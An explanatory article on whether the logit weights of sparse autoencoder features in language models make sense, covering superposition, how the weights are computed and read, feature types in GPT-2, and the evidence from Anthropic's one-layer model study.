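# Do the logit weights of learned features make sense, and what does that show about the features?

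## What is a learned feature, and what are its logit weights?

A learned feature is a recurring pattern in a language model's internal activity that a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out. The feature's logit weights are a list of numbers, one for each word or word fragment the model can produce. Each number is how much the feature, when active, directly raises or lowers the model's score for producing that word or fragment next.

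Logit weights are easy to compute because researchers can multiply matrices they already have, without running any text through the model. The question of whether the weights make sense goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study by the AI company Anthropic of a very small language model. The paper reports that the weights "mostly make sense" and gives this as one reason to believe in superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

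### From tokens to logits

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or, for some scripts, fragments of a single character. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

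The transformer starts by looking up a vector for each token. A vector is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow with a direction and a length. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back in. Attention layers, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on one position at a time. An MLP layer computes a few hundred or a few thousand numbers from the residual stream, passes each through a simple non-linear function to get the activation of one neuron, and adds a weighted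 combination of the activations back to the stream.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding. This matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score, its logit, is the dot product of its own vector with the model's final vector, so the score is high when the two point the same way. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

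P(token *t*) = exp(logit of *t*) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

Since the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is a linear map, the logits are a sum too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) split them into contributions from each attention head, each MLP layer and the original token vector. The split is exact only if the scale in the rescaling step is held fixed, because that scale depends on the whole vector. A component's contribution to this sum is its direct effect on the logits. Its total effect also includes its influence through later layers, which take its output as input and may amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else.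 A feature's logit weights give its direct effect.

### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Neurons would be the obvious parts to study, but only some of them respond to one recognisable thing. Many respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In the image-recognition network Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

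Superposition is the leading explanation for why neurons respond to mixtures of properties. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network that represents each property of its input as a direction, and allows a little overlap, can therefore store far more properties than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to show that the properties then cannot each have their own neuron.

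Overlapping directions interfere with each other, so when one property is present, there is also a faint signal along the directions that overlap with its own. This interference does little harm if each property is rare, because two overlapping properties then seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a tiny network with five properties to store in two dimensions. When the properties were always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each property was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

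Polysemantic neurons aren't enough to show that a model uses superposition, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give a small example. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and meets four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model gets that one right and has to guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the second neuron because its loss is lower, even though it is polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in a way that ruled out superposition, and these still had polysemantic neurons. An argument for superposition in a language model therefore needs other evidence, which came to include logit weights.

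### What a sparse autoencoder learns

If the model stores its properties as overlapping directions, one can try to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this by rebuilding the model's activations out of a limited number of parts. Take **x** to be the vector of neuron activations at one token. The autoencoder approximates it as

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁(**x**) **d**₁ + *f*₂(**x**) **d**₂ + *f*₃(**x**) **d**₃ + …

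Here **b** is a fixed vector, the bias. Each **d** is a direction that stays the same for all text, and each *f* is a number, zero or positive, for how strongly that direction is present at this token. A feature is one direction together with its number. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the *f* values, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained the autoencoder on about 8 billion activation vectors, and the dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues developed the same approach in parallel on somewhat larger models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

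Each feature has two vectors. The encoder direction determines when the feature is active and how strongly. The decoder direction, **d** in the formula, is what the feature contributes when it is active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call these two roles reading and writing, and point out that either may be interpretable without the other. Of the two vectors, only the decoder direction is used to compute the logit weights, so the weights don't directly show which text activates the feature.

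Researchers use "feature" both for the properties that a model supposedly stores and for the units that an autoencoder learns. These may not be the same, so it is safer to use the word only for the learned units.

Bricken and colleagues' best-known example is a feature that fires on text in Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. To get its logit weights, they multiplied its decoder direction by the MLP layer's output weights and then by the unembedding, which gives one number per token. That number is how much one unit of the feature's activation adds to the token's score, relative to other tokens. Most of the numbers are close to zero. A small group of tokens has clearly larger positive values, and these are Arabic characters and the half-characters from which the model assembles Arabic letters, so the model is more likely to predict Arabic text when the feature is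 active.

### The sentence and the argument around it

The remark about logit weights comes in the 2023 paper's closing discussion, in a passage that mostly revises the theory. The toy models had suggested that features spread out roughly evenly, but in the one-layer model they formed clusters. Bricken and colleagues suspected that this was mainly because related features have similar effects on the output. Their example is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The feature for single digits in base64 text predicts nearly the same tokens as the feature for its other characters, except for further digits. The researchers also doubted that every feature has to be a single direction.

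Even so, they wrote that the experiments left them more confident that some version of the superposition hypothesis is true. They cited four observations that they would expect under superposition: the number of interpretable features they had found, the way a feature's activation seems to track intensity or confidence, "the fact that logit weights mostly make sense", and the presence of interference weights, which are small weights that serve no purpose and arise because overlapping directions cannot all be independent.

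Bricken and colleagues don't spell out why superposition should lead to sensible logit weights, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If the model stores separate properties as directions and uses each to adjust its predictions, an autoencoder that recovers one of those directions should also recover an adjustment that suits the property, such as making Arabic letters more likely after Arabic text. The logit weights of a polysemantic neuron should be a jumble. The argument is persuasive mainly because the autoencoder is trained only on the neurons' activations and nothing downstream of them, so training can't favor directions for the neatness of their effects on the output. They make this last point themselves, and treat the downstream effects as a check on the features.

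The argument is weaker as support for superposition in particular. We would expect sensible logit weights whenever the autoencoder finds directions that the model uses for prediction, even if the model has more dimensions than it needs and its directions just don't line up with its neurons. The sentence also leaves open how many features "mostly" covers and what counts as making sense.

### Four claims in one phrase

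In its weakest sense, "the logit weights make sense" means that the tokens with the largest weights form a group that a person can describe. Liu and Deng give examples from a deep layer of Gemma-2-9B, a model with nine billion parameters. One feature's top tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Another's include "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exh" and "exc", which are spelled alike but have no shared meaning. Both groups are easy to describe. Establishing this kind of claim requires only the weights and a judge. But people are good at finding themes in any ten words, so the judge should also see lists from other features, without knowing which are which. Liu and Deng used a language model as a judge under that condition.

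A further claim is that the group fits the contexts in which the feature fires. Checking this also requires samples of text with the feature's activations marked, because the logit weights leave out the encoder direction. The promoted tokens can fit those contexts without matching the tokens the feature fires on. For example, Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that fires on apostrophes and mainly raises the letter "s", which follows the apostrophe in "let's". The sound way to test for fit is to describe the feature from its contexts alone and then check whether the description picks out the top tokens. Bricken and colleagues gave their human rater a looser rubric. Under it, the rater gives a separate score, from 0 to 3, for how well the promoted tokens agree with the rater's interpretation, but is also supposed to consider those tokens when forming the interpretation, which makes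 agreement easier to reach.

Saying that logit weights make sense can also mean that the feature has the effect they indicate when the model runs. Bricken and colleagues give three reasons the weights could overstate this effect: they could be too small to matter once multiplied by realistic activations, the feature could fire only where other features have already made the tokens it promotes nearly impossible, or the approximation for the rescaling step could be poor. In deep models, the response of later layers is a fourth reason. Testing for the effect requires intervening on a running model, either by setting the feature to zero and recording which predictions change (ablation) or by holding it at a high value while the model writes (steering). When Cunningham and colleagues ablated the apostrophe feature, the logit for "s" fell the most. Liu and Deng compared each feature that had a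 coherent token group with one that had none, matched in size and active at the same position. Without such a comparison, a change in the output might only show that removing anything from the model does some damage. A feature can also have a large effect without having any readable tokens, for instance by changing which earlier words the next attention layer draws on.

The boldest reading is that a feature is a unit the model itself works with, which the autoencoder has discovered. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, but noted that similar features turned up in a second model trained from a different random start. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) says that such units would ideally be unique (there is only one correct list), complete (the list leaves nothing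 out) and atomic (no item splits into smaller ones). These properties can be tested by comparing dictionaries of different sizes and trying to split features into parts. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Logit weights are a poor way to detect such mixtures. The calculation is very nearly linear, so a direction that mixes three others has logit weights that mix theirs in the same proportions, and the top tokens of an Einstein feature might well make perfect sense to a reader.

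## How are logit weights calculated and read?

To get the logit weights of a feature in an MLP layer, Bricken and colleagues multiply its decoder direction by the layer's output weights and by the unembedding, with an approximation of the rescaling step in between:

logit weights of feature *i* = **d**ᵢ · W_down · π · L · W_unembed

The first product, **d**ᵢ · W_down, is what one unit of the feature's activation adds to the residual stream. The layer adds its neuron activations times W_down, the matrix of output weights. If we replace the neuron activations with the autoencoder's weighted sum of decoder directions, the layer's output splits into a constant and one term for each feature, *f*ᵢ times **d**ᵢ · W_down.

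The next two factors, π and L, represent the rescaling step before the unembedding, which in this model is a layer norm. A layer norm subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and usually multiplies each entry by a fixed, learned number. The matrix π does the subtraction exactly, because subtracting an average is a linear operation. L is a diagonal matrix, so it multiplies each entry by its own fixed number, which approximates the division and the learned multipliers. The last factor, W_unembed, is the unembedding.

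Many researchers train autoencoders on the residual stream itself instead of on MLP neurons. The decoder direction is then already a residual-stream vector, so W_down drops out. Since π and L are fixed, one can also multiply them into the unembedding beforehand, which leaves

logit weights of feature *i* = **d**ᵢ · W_U

where W_U is the unembedding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give this short formula for SAE features and list several recent papers that use it. In a deep model, both formulas skip every layer between the feature and the output. They assume that vectors in the middle of the model use the same coordinates as the vector at the end, which Zhang and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

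### Where zero is, and which tokens count

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so a token's logit weight is meaningful only relative to the weights of other tokens. If every token has a weight of 4, for example, the feature has no direct effect on the probabilities. Researchers can therefore choose any convenient zero point.

Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's logit weights so that their median is zero. This puts a typical token at zero, since most tokens have similar weights in the middle of the range. Centering on the mean would work less well because a group of strongly promoted tokens pulls the mean upwards.

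They also leave out tokens that appear extremely rarely or never in the training text, and compare these to the "anomalous tokens" found in other models, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". They don't explain the exclusion further, but a plausible reason is that the model has had little chance to learn a sensible vector for a token that almost never comes next in the training text. The token's logit weight could then be large by accident, and a few such tokens could push meaningful ones out of a top-ten list.

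### What a fixed scale leaves out

Logit weights are only roughly in units of real logits, because L uses a constant for a divisor that changes from token to token. If the true divisor on some piece of text is twice the assumed one, the feature's effect on each logit is half the corresponding weight. The error doesn't change the order of the tokens, because the same number divides all of them, so it affects the list of top tokens less than the sizes of the weights.

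The other parts of the layer norm can change the order. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested this on the vectors that individual neurons add to the residual stream in GPT-2. They multiplied each vector by the unembedding, once directly and once after applying a layer norm, and compared the 30 highest-scoring tokens. On average, 64.5% of the tokens in either list were in both. The overlap with lists from random vectors was about zero. Geva and colleagues conclude that both methods show the same concepts. That seems fair for broad themes, but the first ten tokens could still differ noticeably.

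Assuming a fixed scale causes a more serious error when the feature itself changes the divisor. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found a neuron that does this in the last layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 model (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024). Its weights were among the largest of the model's 98,304 neurons, yet its effects on the logits, calculated in the usual way, varied less from token to token than those of any other neuron. This was puzzling because a neuron in the last layer can affect only the output.

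Gurnee and colleagues' explanation was that the neuron lengthens the residual vector in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. When they fixed the neuron's activation at higher values, the layer norm's divisor rose sharply. The logits moved closer together, and the model's predictions became less certain, while the candidate tokens stayed mostly in the same order. They call this kind of neuron an entropy neuron, because entropy measures the uncertainty of a probability distribution. In some cases a higher activation made the predictions more certain, so the mechanism may be more complicated. Still, a feature that worked this way would affect the output even though its logit weights were small and showed no clear pattern.

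### A worked example

Suppose a model has two neurons, a residual stream with two dimensions and a vocabulary of five tokens. All the numbers here are invented, and the layer norm is already part of the unembedding. An autoencoder has found a feature that fires in weather reports, with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). One unit of the first neuron adds (1, −0.5) to the residual stream, and one unit of the second adds (0.5, 1). One unit of the feature therefore adds

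0.6 × (1, −0.5) + 0.8 × (0.5, 1) = (1, 0.5)

Each token's raw score is the dot product of this vector with the token's unembedding vector. The raw score for "rain" is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3. We subtract the median raw score, 0.2, from each raw score to get the logit weights. To get probabilities, we also need the logits that the rest of the model produces, which are listed in the table as starting logits.

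| Token | Unembedding vector | Raw score | Logit weight | Starting logit | Probability, feature off | Probability, activation 1 | Probability, activation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | (1, 0.6) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 7.6% | 18.8% | 79.1% |
| snow | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 7.6% | 14.0% | 17.6% |
| the | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 56.4% | 46.3% | 2.4% |
| and | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 20.7% | 17.0% | 0.9% |
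| piano | (−0.4, 0.2) | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0 | 7.6% | 3.8% | 0.03% |

Each of the last two columns comes from multiplying the logit weights by the activation, adding the results to the starting logits and applying the softmax. The raw scores would give exactly the same probabilities.

"The" and "and" have logit weights of zero, but both become less likely when the feature is active, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the weather words take a larger share. A token with a positive weight can also become less likely. At an activation of 10, "rain" would reach about 95%, and "snow" would fall to about 5%, below its starting probability, despite having the second-highest weight. A positive logit weight therefore means only that the feature makes a token more likely relative to a typical one.

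The starting logits matter just as much, and the feature's logit weights don't include them. If the rest of the model had given "rain" a starting logit of −10, the word would still have a probability below 0.02% at an activation of 5.

### Why weak activations matter less

The effect on the logits grows in proportion to the activation, but the effect on the odds grows exponentially. For any two tokens A and B, a feature with activation *a* multiplies the odds of A against B by

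exp(*a* × (weight of A − weight of B))

In the example, the weights of "rain" and "the" differ by 1.1, which is very close to the natural logarithm of 3. An activation of 1 therefore triples the odds of "rain" against "the". An activation of 2 multiplies the odds by 3², or 9, and an activation of 5 multiplies them by 3⁵, or 243. An activation of 0.1 raises them by only 12%.

A feature changes the output least when it is weakly active, which is useful to know when judging a feature whose weak activations look muddled. When the Arabic feature from the one-layer model is barely active, only 25% of the tokens it fires on are in Arabic script. Above an activation of 5, the share is 98%. Its mistakes are therefore concentrated where they affect the output least.

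The exponential rule covers only the direct effect and assumes that the layer norm's divisor stays constant. These are modest assumptions in a one-layer model, but in larger models, later layers can respond to the feature in ways that don't grow with its activation. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the argument that larger activations have larger effects in those models relies on conjectures and heuristic arguments.

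### Where the method comes from

Researchers were multiplying internal vectors by the unembedding before they had sparse autoencoders. In the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which takes the residual stream of GPT-2 after each layer and multiplies it by the unembedding as if it were the final vector. The resulting predictions often made sense. When the text broke off at "an aut", the top prediction in the middle layers was "oreceptor", and later layers changed this to the correct "oregressive".

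The logit lens is not mathematically guaranteed to work. The post notes that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, and the lens would then return nonsense. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates throughout. Training also penalises large weights, which encourages the model to spread a change over many small steps. The lens still sometimes gave nonsense at the earliest layers, and nostalgebraist warned that the activations probably hold other information that no list of tokens can show.

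Geva and colleagues applied the projection to the model's weights. When a neuron in an MLP layer fires, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. They showed that the neuron's direct effect on a token's score is therefore a static score, the dot product of its vector with the token's vector, multiplied by the activation, which depends on the text. A feature's direct effect is likewise its logit weight multiplied by its activation.

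To test whether the static scores meant anything, Geva and colleagues sampled ten vectors per layer from GPT-2 and from a model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students in language processing looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and marked any pattern that at least four tokens shared. In GPT-2, these patterns covered 37% of the tokens, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same average and spread. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. The static scores therefore carry information, even allowing for the patterns that people find in random lists. The task was hard, taking 8.5 minutes per vector, and Geva and colleagues think their annotators missed many real patterns.

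They then did the same with the output of a whole MLP layer, which is the sum of all its neurons' contributions. Leaving aside punctuation and very common words, patterns covered only 12% of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 20% in the Wikipedia model. Adding many contributions seems to blur the groups of tokens that the separate vectors promote. This is a reason to break activations into parts, as a sparse autoencoder does, before projecting them.

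### Reading the lists and the histogram

Most people first see logit weights on a feature's dashboard, a web page that also shows examples of text on which the feature fires. The dashboard has a short list of the tokens with the highest weights and another of those with the lowest. The top list is usually more informative. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, studied features from the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found that the two lists were rarely both readable. In one typical case, feature 6649, the top tokens relate to statistics and the bottom ones have no obvious connection.

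Two lists of ten tokens cover only 0.04% of GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, so dashboards also show a histogram of all the weights. As with the Arabic feature, most weights are usually too small to interpret and form one large central hump, while the few outliers on the right are often the readable tokens. Some features have a second hump or a long tail, which the lists can't show. The purpose of feature 4467 isn't obvious from its dashboard, but when Bloom and Lin coloured the histogram by whether each token begins with a space, the two colours separated, showing that the feature promotes tokens without a space. This pattern can be hard to see in a list, because ten tokens from such a large group may have nothing else in common.

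Researchers can't inspect hundreds of thousands of histograms by eye, so they summarise their shapes with three statistics. The standard deviation measures how widely the weights spread. Skewness measures whether the longer tail is on the right (positive) or the left (negative). Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. It is the mean of the fourth power of each weight's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations, so it is very sensitive to small groups of outliers. In a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, a single token ten standard deviations from the average adds 0.2 to the kurtosis, and fifteen such tokens add about 3, as much as an entire normal distribution.

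Gurnee and colleagues had used these statistics to sort neurons. Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skewness, and raise the scores of a small group of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skewness, and lower the scores of a group of tokens, such as those containing an opening bracket. Partition neurons have a large spread, because they raise the scores of one large part of the vocabulary and lower the scores of the rest.

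Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons, which make a group of tokens such as years less likely, fire far more often when the next token belongs to that group. They suspect that a neuron that suppresses years acts when a year is plausible but uncertain, and corrects for other neurons that predict it too strongly. The tokens with the lowest logit weights are therefore a poor guide to the text in which a neuron fires.

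### Four types of feature in GPT-2

Bloom and Lin applied the same statistics to SAE features and described four types, including prediction features and local context features. Prediction features have high skewness and a moderate standard deviation, between 0.03 and 0.07. They promote recognisable groups of tokens, such as digits, words in capitals or verbs in a particular form. Local context features have very high kurtosis and promote only a few tokens. The most extreme examples seem to predict a closing bracket or quotation mark.

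Partition features have a large standard deviation and low kurtosis, and in the clearest cases the distribution has two separate humps. To the researchers' surprise, the humps corresponded to whether a token begins with a space, whether it begins with a capital letter, or some combination of the two. Suppression features have negative skewness. Unlike the suppression neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' study, they have low kurtosis, and Bloom and Lin were unsure where to draw the line between them and partition features. The shared name may be misleading, since slightly lowering the logits of a large part of the vocabulary differs from strongly lowering those of a few tokens.

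### Testing for a group of tokens

The three statistics show that a histogram has an unusual shape, but they don't identify the tokens responsible. To do that, Bloom and Lin adapted a test from biology that checks whether a known set of genes is unusually active in a sample. They call their version token set enrichment analysis.

The researcher first draws up sets of tokens that a feature might promote. Bloom and Lin made some of their sets with simple spelling rules, including one of 2,775 tokens in capitals. They made others using software that labels parts of speech, and from lists of the 300 most common American names for boys and for girls.

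The next step is to rank all the tokens by logit weight for each feature and go down the ranking from the top, keeping a running total. The total rises at each token in the set and falls at every other token. In the weather example, suppose each member adds ½ and each non-member subtracts ⅓, so the total ends at zero. For the set "rain" and "snow", the total reaches its maximum possible value of 1 after two tokens. For "snow" and "piano", it never gets above ⅙. A set bunched at the top of the ranking therefore gets a high score.

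The researcher then plots the scores for all the features and checks the highest-scoring ones by colouring each feature's histogram to show which tokens are in the set. This check is necessary because Bloom and Lin skipped the usual calculation of how often such scores would arise by chance. They also didn't propose a threshold for counting a result as real.

The test described feature 89 better than the dashboard did. The top tokens on the dashboard were all a space followed by two capital letters, which suggested a narrow feature. But the test gave a high score to the set of all-caps tokens, and the histogram confirmed that the feature promotes many of them. In sample texts, the feature also seemed to help the model predict other all-caps tokens.

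Feature 5382 had the highest score, for the set of verbs ending in "-ing". The few words in the set with low weights were ones such as "Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the software had wrongly labelled as verbs. The feature therefore separated verbs from other words ending in "-ing" better than the labels did.

The test can mislead. For example, feature 2896 seems to relate to gender more generally, but it looked like a feature that predicts male names because it scored much higher for boys' names than for girls' names. The common boys' names weren't its most promoted tokens. Titles such as "Mr" and less common male names also ranked high, and the ten lowest tokens were strongly associated with women. In sample texts, the feature often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his". The test only covered the sets that Bloom and Lin had given it, so it couldn't identify a broader link to gender.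 The skewness wasn't negative, so it gave no hint that the feature might be suppressing words about women.

Overlapping sets cause a similar problem. Feature 18006 scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, but many English words, such as "pledged", are both. To tell which group the feature promotes, one would have to look at verbs whose two forms differ, such as "began" and "begun". Bloom and Lin didn't pursue this.

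They acknowledge that they didn't count how many features belong to each type or set exact boundaries between the types, and that they examined only one layer in detail. Their case studies come from the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, which are the most likely to promote a clear group of tokens, so these examples can't show how often an ordinary feature has readable logit weights.

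## How well did logit weights make sense in the one-layer model?

To find out how often ordinary features have readable logit weights, researchers need a sample that wasn't hand-picked. Bricken and colleagues closely studied four hand-picked features, then had a human rater and a language model each score features from such a sample. Features did far better than neurons in both tests, but it is much harder to tell from the results how many features have sensible logit weights.

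### The model and the features that counted

The one-layer model has 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. That is a lot for such a small model, and they hoped the long training would produce cleaner features.

They also chose a single layer because it makes a feature's effect on the output easy to analyse. Only the rescaling step and the unembedding come after the MLP layer, so a feature's direct effect is also its total effect. This is close to the best possible setting for logit weights. The researchers acknowledge that this simplicity may also make their results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

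Of the 4,096 features in the main dictionary, 168 were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues left both groups out of their statistics, which leaves 3,636 features. Excluding the dead features is harmless because they never affect the output. Excluding the ultra-rare ones is more debatable, because they make up 7% of the dictionary and almost none of them were interpretable. But they hardly ever affect a prediction, and the researchers think they are a by-product of how the autoencoder was trained, with no counterpart in the model.

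### Four features chosen for ease of analysis

The four hand-picked features fire on Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 strings and Hebrew script. To check this, Bricken and colleagues wrote a formula, which they call a proxy, for each context. It estimates how much more likely a piece of text is in that context than in the training text as a whole. The DNA proxy, for example, treats a sequence as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G. They measured how closely each feature's activation follows its proxy and looked for the neuron whose activations were most similar to the feature's.

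| Feature fires on | Tokens it raises most | Correlation with proxy | Most similar neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | Arabic characters and parts of characters | 0.74 | Fires on a mixture of non-English languages |
| DNA sequences | Combinations of DNA letters, such as "AGT" and "GCC" | 0.80 | Fires on DNA only as a tiny share of its text |
| Base64 strings | Fragments typical of base64, such as "zf" and "mF" | 0.38 | Also fires on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses |
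| Hebrew script | Hebrew characters and parts of characters | 0.55 | The same neuron as for Arabic |

The low figure for base64 is probably due to the proxy, which also gives high scores to hexadecimal strings. Those strings use only some of base64's characters and have their own feature.

The Arabic feature is very specific to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The tokens it makes more likely also fit the point in the text where it fires. Many Arabic characters take up two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the second. The next token is often the first half of another character, and two common first halves are among the tokens with high logit weights. A separate feature fires on first halves. Similarly, a Hebrew feature fires on the usual first half of a Hebrew character and makes the tokens that can complete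 it more likely.

The DNA feature sometimes fires on text that isn't DNA. In the string "5'-TCT", for example, it fires on the punctuation before the letters. This makes sense because the feature raises the probability of DNA tokens, and a DNA sequence should come next.

The other three histograms look much like the Arabic feature's, with a small group of tokens from the feature's context to the right of the main hump. The gap between the groups is clear for Arabic, but for base64 they overlap, and Bricken and colleagues give a good reason for this. The token "fr" can occur in a base64 string, but it is also a common abbreviation for French, so it may already have a high score for other reasons, and raising the score further could make it too high. The same problem applies to any short run of English letters, whereas Arabic characters occur almost only in Arabic script.

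The neurons' logit weights are much less specific than the features'. The neuron closest to the Arabic feature has some of its highest weights on Russian and Korean tokens, while its weights for Arabic tokens are only slightly positive overall, and some are negative. The neuron closest to the base64 feature raises the logits of base64 tokens a little, but it raises those of some other tokens, such as file name endings, more.

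These neurons match the features poorly. The correlation between the base64 feature and its closest neuron is only 0.18, and for Hebrew it is 0.1. The researchers also looked through the 20 texts on which each neuron fires most strongly, and found Arabic in only one text, for one neuron. The Arabic feature is spread over many neurons, so nobody would have found it by studying neurons one at a time. Twenty-seven neurons contribute at least 0.1 to its decoder direction, and the three largest contributions are negative.

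Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked these features because a simple formula can recognise their contexts. They could not have written such a formula for text about fantasy games. The choice matters even more for logit weights than for activations. A context with its own alphabet also has its own tokens, so a feature for that context can raise them with little risk of error, and a reader will recognise them at once. A feature for fantasy games has to raise words that are also common elsewhere, so its list of top tokens could easily look less tidy.

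Some of the paper's other examples involve ordinary words. In a dictionary of only 512 features, one feature fires mostly on "the" in mathematical prose and makes words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely to come next. A larger dictionary, with 16,384 features, has several narrower versions. The one for machine learning does this for "dataset" and "classifier", the one for abstract algebra for "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and field theory for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The logit weights follow fairly fine distinctions between contexts, even though the features fire on the same word. The researchers selected these examples, however, so they show that logit weights can make this much sense but not how often they do.

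### Does the output change as the weights indicate?

Logit weights could overstate a feature's effect if they are too small to matter, if other features outweigh them, or if the fixed scale is a poor approximation. Bricken and colleagues used ablation to check for this. They subtracted the Arabic feature's contribution from the neuron activations on each token of a text, ran the rest of the model, and compared the probability of each token in the text with its original probability.

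Ablation measures the feature's effect at its real activations, with the rest of the model running and the real layer norm applied. If any of the three problems were serious, the change in the output should have been small or erratic. In the example the researchers describe in detail, every token in Arabic script became harder to predict without the feature, but the full stop became easier to predict. Across their samples, the only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The effect was larger where the feature was more active, but still visible at about half the activation.

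The second check was steering, which the researchers call pinning. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, which it would normally continue with the next numbers. When they pinned the Arabic feature at its highest observed activation, the model's text changed to match their interpretation of the feature. They report that pinning features generally produces text that matches their interpretations.

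Pinning a feature is a weaker check than ablating it on real text. A feature's effect on the odds of a token grows exponentially with its activation, so a feature held at its maximum can dominate the output even if it makes little difference at its usual values. The Arabic feature also wouldn't normally fire in a list of numbers, so the pinning experiment can't show whether other features usually cancel its effect. Ablation on real text avoids both problems. But ablation in this form only measures the effect on the tokens that come next in the text, whereas with pinning the model can output any token in its vocabulary.

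In a one-layer model, neither check could easily have contradicted the logit weights, because apart from the layer norm, the change in each logit is the activation times the logit weight. The experiments were still useful, since they show that the effects are large enough to matter and that the fixed scale is a fair approximation. But the agreement follows largely from the model's design, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence that the features are meaningful. The researchers also published ablations for every feature in an online viewer, but their argument relies on reading examples, and they give no figure for how often the effects fit.

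### The human rater's scores

To study typical features, Bricken and colleagues had a co-author, Adam Jermyn, score a random selection of features and neurons without knowing which was which. He scored 412 activation intervals across 162 features and neurons. An interval is a narrow band of activation strengths, and the researchers sampled from 11 of them, spread evenly up to the maximum. They included weaker activations because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one thing if one reads only the texts on which they fire most strongly.

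The rater first forms an interpretation and then gives points on several scales:

- up to 3 for confidence in the interpretation
- up to 5 for how well the tokens with high activations fit it
- up to 3 for how well the promoted tokens fit it
- up to 3 for how specific it is

The rater can add one point if some of the promoted tokens don't fit but a clear gap in logit weight separates them from those that do. The maximum score is 14, because the extra point isn't available when all the promoted tokens fit. The median feature interval scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they call this cut-off very subjective.

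This is strong evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons, at least for this rater, but weaker evidence about logit weights. The items unrelated to promoted tokens add up to 11 points, so a feature with meaningless logit weights could still score 11 and count as quite interpretable. A score of 12 requires only one point for the promoted tokens. Since the median was 12, we can conclude from the totals only that at least half of the feature intervals earned at least one such point.

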